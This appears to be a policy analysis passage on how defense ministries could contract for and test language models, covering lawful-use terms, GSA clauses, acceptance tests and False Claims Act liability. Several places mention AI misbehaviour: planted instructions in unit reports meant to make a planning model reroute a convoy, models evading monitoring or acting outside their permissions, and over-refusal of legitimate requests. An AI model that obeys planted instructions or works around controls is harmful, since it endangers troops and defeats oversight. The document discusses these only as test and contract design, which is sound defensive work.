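The House's defense bill would go further by limiting the contract clauses that apply to commercial products, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). The Senate's more cautious version would create a trial program that places experts in commercial buying alongside certain program teams.

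However, the commercial rules leave buyers some room, because what a vendor "customarily" provides can change. OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown unpublished data to METR, so a buyer could argue that confidential review is becoming normal practice. The Pentagon can also buy through "other transaction" agreements, as it did with OpenAI in 2025. These fall outside most purchasing rules and leave both sides free to negotiate terms. Under such an agreement, the Pentagon could legally ask for test records, but OpenAI could refuse to supply them.

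### Lawful-use terms and the dispute with Anthropic

In its recent negotiations with AI companies, the Pentagon has pushed hardest for freedom to use their models. Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Vincent reports that in May the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to run their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The department also asked OpenAI for a model with fewer refusals.

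Anthropic was not among the eight companies. It had objected to its models being used for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military use. The government moved to end some of Anthropic's contracts, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., alleging unlawful retaliation.

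In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures at issue. In April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported in June that both cases were continuing and that Hegseth had refused to reconsider the designation. On October 8, Vincent described the dispute as ongoing.

The General Services Administration, a civilian agency that buys for many others, has softened its draft AI contract terms by dropping an "all lawful purposes" provision, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026).

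Lawful-use terms settle who decides how the military uses a model, but they do not establish that the model works, and they may make evidence of that harder to get. A vendor that has agreed to every lawful use cannot test them all, and if one goes wrong, it can reasonably reply that the buyer chose that use. A ministry that wants assurance about using a model to order parts has to name that use in the contract, even if it keeps the right to other uses.

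### Bargaining power

The Pentagon has less influence over AI developers than the size of its budget suggests. A two-year, $200 million contract comes to $100 million a year, or 0.5% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in annual sales. Aircraft suppliers often have few other customers for a military product, while AI developers could survive losing the Pentagon's business.

The Pentagon's other advantages may matter more. Work on classified networks can help a company win business from other agencies and allied governments. Officials can also use competition among the eight suppliers as leverage, although some, such as Oracle, mainly supply the computing on which other companies' models run. The Anthropic case shows that the department is willing to exclude a leading developer. That may persuade other vendors to accept its terms on use, but they can do so without disclosing anything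 new about their tests.

A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. Once a model runs on the depot's network, replacing it means repeating every depot test, and the vendor knows this. The buyer's next good opportunity is when the contract is up for extension. OMB already directs agencies to add the Unbiased AI Principles to existing contracts before they exercise an option to extend. The Pentagon could ask for safety records at the same point.

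### British and NATO practice

Britain's Ministry of Defence also approves its own aircraft, but it changed the process after the Nimrod loss. Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for airworthiness were too close to those managing budgets and schedules. In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, which writes the rules and certifies military aircraft. The authority belongs to the ministry, so it lacks the FAA's independence, but it does not run the programs it judges. Defence Standard 00-56 requires suppliers to manage safety throughout a contract and provide the evidence the ministry needs for its safety case.

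The UK Ministry of Defence issued a directive on AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers the ministry's own teams as they develop, buy and use AI, and it requires the ministry's main organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. A British team that buys a language model therefore has to account for the risks itself, whatever the vendor's system card contains. The directive does not bind an American developer, so the team still depends on its contract with the vendor.

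NATO publishes common standards for defense contracts, including quality requirements for software suppliers, but it does not certify equipment for its members. Members also agree to check suppliers for one another. If the Dutch defense ministry buys a radio from an American company, it can ask US officials to inspect the factory on its behalf. This arrangement would suit a small country buying AI, which has little hope of sending its own inspectors into an AI laboratory. But the inspectors check a supplier against the contract, so the contract would first have to specify what the AI developer must show them.

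## Which certification features a defense contract could require

A contract can require an AI vendor to hand over evidence only if that evidence exists or the vendor knows how to produce it. The table sorts ten features of aviation and medical-device certification on that basis.

| Feature | Obtainable? | Contract form | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version identification | Now | Version description with hashes, delivered with every release | The vendor; the ministry can check the hashes if it runs the model |
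| Notice of changes | Now | Clause with a notice period and a definition of "change" | The model's developer |
| Incident notices | Now | Clause with a deadline and a definition of "incident" | The developer, and whoever monitors the ministry's own system |
| Signed statement of accuracy | Now | Certificate from a named executive with each delivery | The vendor's test and security staff |
| List of known defects | Now | Deliverable document with regular updates | The developer |
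| Safety case for a stated use | With effort | Deliverable document that the ministry must approve | The vendor for the model, the ministry for its staff and procedures |
| Access for government testers | With effort | Clause covering versions, time and reporting rights | The testers, once they have run the tests |
| Records behind the card's claims | With effort | Right to inspect at the developer's premises | The developer |
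| Tracing requirements to weights | Not with present methods | None; ask for records of data and training instead | Nobody |
| Proof of a very low failure rate | Not with present methods | None; ask for a measured limit on failures in the stated use | Nobody |

### Evidence a ministry could get now

The General Services Administration (GSA) already puts some of these terms in its contracts. On October 19, 2026, a new clause took effect for purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists the deadlines. The contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the model, and must pass on a developer's announcement that it is retiring a model within five business days of the announcement. It must report a security incident that affects government data, or a material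 violation of the clause, within 72 hours.

A ministry that copied this clause would still have gaps in its incident reporting, because GSA designed the clause mainly to protect data. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the final version covers only incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. If a model sent a convoy over a weak bridge, the vendor would probably not have to report it, because the error would not compromise that data. A defense contract should therefore define an incident to include actions outside the model's permissions, evasion of monitoring, and errors that could have injured someone.

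The contract also needs to define "material change". Otherwise a vendor could decide that a stricter refusal setting does not count. The ministry could attach the configuration index (the list of everything that identifies the delivered system) to the contract and require notice when any item on it changes.

A retirement notice may also come too late. If a developer gives a reseller a month's warning and the reseller takes its full five business days to pass it on, the ministry has about three weeks to test a replacement. The GSA clause requires the contractor to make its best efforts to provide the successor model, but a ministry that has tested the old model may want to keep it. It could negotiate a right to run the accepted version for another six months.

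Identifying the version takes the vendor almost no effort. It already has to know which files it has put on which servers, and a computer can calculate a hash in minutes. Developers also publish many of their models' weaknesses, so a defect list would mostly contain what they already know about the configuration on sale, plus anything they learned after the system card came out. A vendor might worry that the list would help attackers, but the ministry could restrict who sees it.

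Companies that sell to the US government are used to signing certificates. The GSA clause lets contractors use signed statements from subcontractors as evidence of compliance, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But a reseller can sign only for what it knows, so the ministry would need the developer to sign statements about the model, or at least a subcontract that requires the developer to supply the facts.

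### Evidence that would take more work

A vendor asked for a safety case would be doing much of the work for the first time. The vendor knows how often the model makes mistakes, but it would need the ministry to explain who reviews the model's answers, how rushed those reviewers are and what happens if they miss an error. The contract should assign each claim in the safety case to the vendor or the ministry and name a person responsible for the whole argument.

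Developers have already let outsiders test unreleased models, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, but on terms the developers offered. A contract could fix those terms in advance, giving government testers 20 working days with the version the ministry will receive, with its reasoning visible, and permission to report all their findings within the government. The ministry would also need testers with the right skills and a security clearance, and many such people could earn more at the companies whose models they would test.

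Records are harder to get because they may reveal how a developer trains its models. A ministry could request only the records that support the claims it relies on. If it relies on Anthropic's figure for how often a model works around controls, for example, inspectors could read samples of both the flagged and the unflagged completions at Anthropic's offices. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given METR comparable access.

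### Evidence that no vendor can supply yet

Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a language model, so a vendor that advertises "traceability" probably means something else. In the GSA clause, the word means records of what the system did. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a system that retrieves documents or acts as an agent must provide a summary of its recorded steps. The clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

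Such a record would still let an officer see that a plan relied on a bridge survey from March and that the system never opened the one from June. The record would not show what in the model's training led it to stop searching.

The ministry also cannot prove that a model fails seriously no more than once in a million uses, because by the rule of three that would take three million independent trials without a failure. It can instead test against a less strict limit and put controls around the model so that a single mistake does less harm.

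### A planning assistant on a classified network

Suppose a US headquarters wants a model to draft movement plans, which assign supplies to trucks and set each truck's route and schedule. The model runs on government computers without internet access. It can read unit reports, maps and bridge surveys, but only an officer can turn a draft into an order. The one-year contract is worth $6 million.

The OMB purchasing rules would not bind this purchase, because the network is a national security system. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon's templates cover such systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The headquarters would therefore have to write its own requirements into the contract. The table compares these requirements with a sensible list for a tool that helps staff write letters on an unclassified network.

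| Document or notice | Planning assistant | Office writing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Version description | Hashes and settings for every item in the configuration index | Model name and release date |
| Test report | Results for the delivered configuration, and a list of system-card results that no longer apply | The public system card |
| Known defects | Full list, updated monthly | Short list in the user guide |
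| Safety case | Written with the headquarters and approved by a senior officer | None; one page of permitted uses |
| Operating limits | Languages, map formats, largest plan, and conditions in which staff must stop using it | User guide |
| Signed statement | With each delivery, covering the vendor's part of every document above | Once a year |
| Notice of changes | 30 days; the headquarters may refuse the change | 30 days |
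| Incident notice | 72 hours, including unsafe behavior by the same model at other customers | 72 hours, for data leaks |
| Exit terms | Six more months with the accepted version; export of all logs | Export of files |

The signed statement could be short: "After reasonable inquiry, I believe these documents are accurate and omit no material fact." The signer should be senior enough to make the engineers answer questions.

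### Acceptance tests

The headquarters would run the acceptance tests itself, on a copy of the classified network, before making the final payment:

- **Identity.** Engineers calculate the hashes and compare them with the version description.
- **Permissions.** Testers try to make the model's account issue an order. The network should block every attempt, whatever the model does.
- **Accuracy.** The model drafts plans for 1,000 past or invented problems, and officers look for serious errors.
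- **Planted instructions.** Testers hide text in 300 unit reports telling the model to reroute a convoy.
- **Refusals.** The model receives 300 legitimate requests that involve ammunition, fuel or casualties.
- **Missing information.** Testers remove a bridge survey and check that the model reports the gap instead of inventing a weight limit.
- **Staff review.** Officers check 200 drafts, 20 of which contain a serious error that testers put there.

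The accuracy test needs a pass mark. Suppose the headquarters will accept serious errors in fewer than 1% of drafts. The simplest test would be 300 plans with no serious errors, which supports that limit with 95% confidence. But this test would often reject a good model. If the model's true error rate were 0.2%, its chance of passing would be:

0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

A test of 1,000 plans that allows up to four serious errors is fairer. A model with a 1% error rate would pass about 3% of the time, while one with a 0.2% rate would pass about 95% of the time. If an officer needs half an hour to grade a plan, the larger test takes 500 hours of grading, or two and a half weeks for five officers. At $100 an hour, that would cost $50,000, less than 1% of the contract price.

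The staff review shows how many errors officers would miss. If they find 16 of the 20 planted errors, they miss 20%. If the model makes a serious error in 1% of its drafts, about 0.2% of the approved plans would contain one, or one every 50 days at ten plans a day. The real rate could be higher, because a model's own mistakes may be more plausible than planted ones, and officers who know they are in a test may read more carefully.

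The headquarters should also measure how often its officers make serious errors when they plan without the assistant. If the rate is one plan in 1,000, the assistant could pass every test and still make the convoys less safe.

### When to test again

Aviation engineers face a similar question about the software tools they use in certification. Zietsman explains how DO-330, the standard for qualifying those tools, deals with reuse:

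- If the tool, its requirements and its environment are all the same, the earlier qualification still counts.
- If only the environment has changed, the applicant has to show that the new one is equivalent.
- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant has to qualify it again, and an impact analysis determines how much of the work to repeat.

The headquarters could adopt the same rule. Moving the model to new servers would be a change of environment, so the vendor would have to show that the model gives equivalent answers on a sample of plans. New weights would be a change of tool, and the headquarters would normally repeat all the tests because retraining can affect any ability.

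Other events should also trigger a retest, even if the files are identical. The headquarters might want to use the assistant for evacuating casualties, or in another country where the maps use different units. Another customer might report a serious failure of the same model, or staff might notice more errors in their daily checks. The contract could also set an expiry date, such as 12 months after the last full test.

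The writing tool needs far less. Staff could try it on 100 documents before accepting it, and again when the vendor replaces the model. The main danger is that people start using it for other tasks. For example, an officer might paste in a convoy schedule and ask for a better order of departure, although nobody has tested the tool for planning.

A headquarters might also be tempted to call its planning assistant a pilot project. Langevin (2026) explains in the Federation of American Scientists article *Who Governs Government AI?* that OMB exempts limited pilots from its full risk-management rules for high-impact AI. Those rules do not cover national security systems, but a defense office may still use them as a model. The exemption makes sense for a trial with invented convoys, but a pilot that moves real trucks has the same hazards as the finished system.

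### What a signed statement adds

If the planning assistant does not match its documents, the headquarters can use ordinary contract remedies, such as withholding payment or ending the contract. A false signed statement could also expose the vendor to the False Claims Act. Private citizens can sue under the Act on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, so an engineer at the vendor who knew about a hidden defect would have a financial reason to report it.

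Suppose the vendor's engineers found that the model sometimes reads short tons as metric tons. It would then rate a 60-ton bridge about 10% stronger than it is. The vendor leaves this off the defect list, an executive signs the statement, and the company sends 12 monthly invoices. The government would have to show four things, each more likely than not:

1. **A false statement.** The executive certified that the documents omitted no material fact, but they omitted this one.
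2. **Knowledge.** The company knew the statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or acted with reckless disregard for the truth. The government does not have to prove that anyone meant to defraud it. An honest mistake is not enough, but an executive who signed without asking the test team anything could be reckless.
3. **Materiality.** The omission could naturally have influenced the government's decision to pay. A fault that could put a truck in a river probably would.
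4. **A claim for payment.** The vendor's invoices would satisfy this.

A contractor can also be liable without signing a separate statement. Gallagher (2026), an ethics speaker who works with federal contractors, describes the theory of implied certification, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). In that case, a clinic had billed the government for therapy by staff who lacked the required qualifications. The court held that a bill can be misleading if it describes the service but omits the company's failure to meet an important requirement. A signed statement makes the government's case easier because the government doesn't have to argue about what an invoice implied.

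The vendor would owe triple damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the headquarters paid $6 million for a model that was worth only $4 million with the defect, the loss would be $2 million, which triples to $6 million. At recent rates of about $14,000 to $28,000 per claim, the 12 invoices would add roughly $170,000 to $340,000 in penalties.

The signed statement should cover facts, because an honest opinion is hard to prove false. In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a doctor's reasonable judgment that a patient was terminally ill was not false just because another doctor disagreed. Another appeals court has taken a different view. A vendor's opinion that its model is "safe for planning" would lead to the same argument, whereas a statement that the vendor ran 1,000 tests on the version with a particular hash and recorded seven failures is either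 true or false.

The federal government recovered more than $6.8 billion under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *False Claims Act Enforcement and Litigation Trends Coming Out of 2025* (2026). Much of that came from health care. Mondaq's *The Expanding False Claims Act*, a reprint of a K&L Gates alert, mentions a $428 million settlement with a federal contractor. The contractor was Raytheon, and the allegations included certifying false cost data to the Pentagon.

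*Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025) reports that the potential value of federal AI contracts grew from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal 2022 and 2023, so AI vendors have reason to pay attention to the False Claims Act. But no court appears to have decided whether a false system card can support a claim under the act.

The closest precedent may be cybersecurity. The security company Cyble notes that the Justice Department does not pursue a contractor just for being hacked, but may pursue one that falsely claimed to meet security requirements. Similarly, a successful jailbreak would not by itself make an AI vendor liable.

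### How the government's own knowledge weakens a claim

In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court also said that if officials pay a claim in full although they know the contractor broke a requirement, the payment is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. If the headquarters finds in March that the hashes do not match but says nothing and pays the remaining invoices, the vendor could argue that the exact version never mattered to its customer.

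The government's knowledge can also help the vendor on the second point it has to contest. If the vendor's engineers told the contracting officer about the confusion over tons, prosecutors would struggle to show that the company knowingly deceived the government. The defense may fail if the vendor told only a technician who had no say over payment, or described a serious fault as a minor one.

Labeling a requirement "material" in the contract, as OMB advises, helps show that it is material but does not settle the question. Under *Escobar*, courts may consider the label, but they also look at what officials did when a vendor failed to comply.

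Under these rules, the more records the ministry's inspectors read, the more easily the vendor can argue that the government knew about a defect. The ministry should still inspect, because preventing a bridge accident matters more than winning a lawsuit afterward. The headquarters should answer every disclosed defect in writing. It could withhold money, demand a correction by a certain date, or accept the risk over a named officer's signature. If it accepts the risk, it will probably lose any fraud claim over that defect, but it will have made an informed decision.

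The False Claims Act protects only US government money. A ministry elsewhere would have to rely on its own law of contract and fraud.

### Cost and delay

The strongest practical objection to aviation-style evidence is its cost. Reliable figures are scarce because companies rarely publish their certification budgets. Vance Hilderman, a consultant who advises aircraft suppliers, has estimated that following the DO-178 standard adds about 25% to 40% to the cost of a well-run software project. His estimate is a rule of thumb, and badly run projects can cost far more.

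Medical-device makers report much larger sums. Josh Makower and colleagues surveyed more than 200 companies in 2010 and estimated that bringing a 510(k) device from concept to clearance cost an average of $31 million, including $24 million for activities linked to the FDA. The companies estimated their own costs and industry groups supported the study, so the figures may be too high. The FDA's fee in fiscal 2026 was about $26,000 for a standard 510(k) and about $579,000 for a premarket approval application.

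Review can also take months or years. The FDA's goal for a 510(k) is an average of 112 days from filing to decision, including the time the maker takes to answer questions. Its goal for a premarket approval is 180 days of review, or 320 if it consults an outside panel. In aviation, Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after about 70 days, which is shorter than even the FDA's 510(k) goal.

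Kierans and colleagues reply that documentation and outside validation have helped aviation innovate, because companies know what they must do to limit their liability. They give no cost figures, and aircraft designs do change slowly. A better reply is that a defense ministry does not need the whole aviation process. Most of the documents for the planning assistant already exist in some form, and the largest acceptance test would cost about $50,000. The safety case would cost the most, because it would take months of work by people who understand both convoys and language models.

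### Models that change every few weeks

Rute Sofia and her colleagues at fortiss, a German research institute, describe a "lifecycle paradox" in *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez et al., 2026). Military vehicles and aircraft last for decades, they argue, while their software and AI models may need updates within days. A purchasing system built around one final delivery cannot keep up with those updates. An approval process that starts again with every update would leave soldiers with old software while an enemy adapts.

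Sofia and colleagues propose incremental certification, in which engineers re-examine only the parts of the safety argument that a change affects. This would work well for changes to a planning system's map display or list of permissions. It would save little work when the vendor replaces the model, since a new model can behave differently on any task. The method is also unfinished. Sofia and colleagues recommend demonstrating it between 2027 and 2029, and fortiss is offering its own tools and services for the work.

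A ministry can also decline most updates. If a full round of tests takes five weeks, a headquarters that accepted a new model every ten weeks would spend half the year testing, while one that accepted two a year would spend ten weeks. The headquarters would miss some improvements, and attackers might learn to exploit the older model. It could reduce the risk of attack by updating filters separately and keeping the model on its closed network. A vendor may charge for supporting an old version, so the price belongs in the original contract.

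### Trade secrets and vendors who walk away

AI companies have good reason to protect their weights, training data and methods, and OMB already discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data. GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A defense contract with the same exemption would need to define it narrowly, or a vendor could call a failed safety test a trade secret. The ministry could let a vendor withhold its training methods but not the results of tests on the product it sells.

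Vendors may also refuse to sell on these terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that sell commercial products to the government. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), it argued in August that GSA's draft departed from commercial practice and would hinder the adoption of AI. Mondaq expects industry complaints to continue because the final clause still overrides a vendor's standard commercial terms.

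GSA's first draft of the clause, in March, would have banned AI components made or controlled by companies outside the United States. GSA dropped that ban in June and later gave contractors more protection for their existing intellectual property. The final clause still has firm deadlines for notices, which suggests that vendors can accept them. This evidence is preliminary, because GSA did not plan to add the clause to its main schedule contracts until November.

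Losing a vendor would be disruptive but manageable. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, after the dispute with Anthropic, officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work to other companies by October. That dispute was about permitted uses, so it is weak evidence of whether vendors would leave over test records. A ministry can lower the risk of losing vendors by asking several bidders for the same documents and awarding points for them before making any compulsory.

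### Paperwork in place of judgment

Officials can collect every document on the list without reading any. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry had let people overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Britain's Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case before the fatal 2006 crash. Gallagher thinks most organizations that sign federal certifications take too little care over them.

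The US government's record of following its own AI rules is also discouraging. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under the main federal AI policies. Nearly half of agencies had not published a required list of their AI uses, even though they were using machine learning. She blames a shortage of staff with the right skills, and a longer contract would make that shortage worse.

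The best protection is to ask for fewer documents and make someone use each one. In the planning purchase, the testers would compare the defect list with their own results, and the officer who approves the safety case could refuse it. Under the OMB rules that Langevin describes, someone who did not help develop an agency's high-impact AI must also review it, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. If nobody at the headquarters can explain what a document is for, the contract should not require it.

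### Test results the vendor cannot see

A classified test can find a fault that the ministry isn't allowed to describe to the people who could fix it. Suppose the planning assistant repeatedly misreads one kind of report about enemy artillery. The headquarters can't send the report to engineers who lack clearances, and even naming the subject of the failed test might reveal military plans. The fault would then remain in the next version, and other customers with the same model would not learn of it.

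Unclassified contracts also treat information about use as sensitive. The GSA clause protects records that would reveal how the government works or what its priorities are, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A vendor therefore cannot assume it may collect detailed usage data to find the problem itself.

The vendor could keep a few cleared engineers who can see the original test, or the headquarters could write an unclassified copy with invented units and places. Testers would first have to run the copy to check that the fault still appears, because changing the details may make it disappear. If the fault is gone, they could send the vendor a general description of it, such as "confuses grid references in long reports", and see whether the next version does better on the classified test.

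The contract also has to let the vendor use what it receives to improve its models. To protect government information, GSA's clause prohibits contractors from training or improving models with government data unless the contract expressly permits it. If a ministry copied that clause without an exception, the vendor's engineers could receive an unclassified example of the fault but have no right to train on it.
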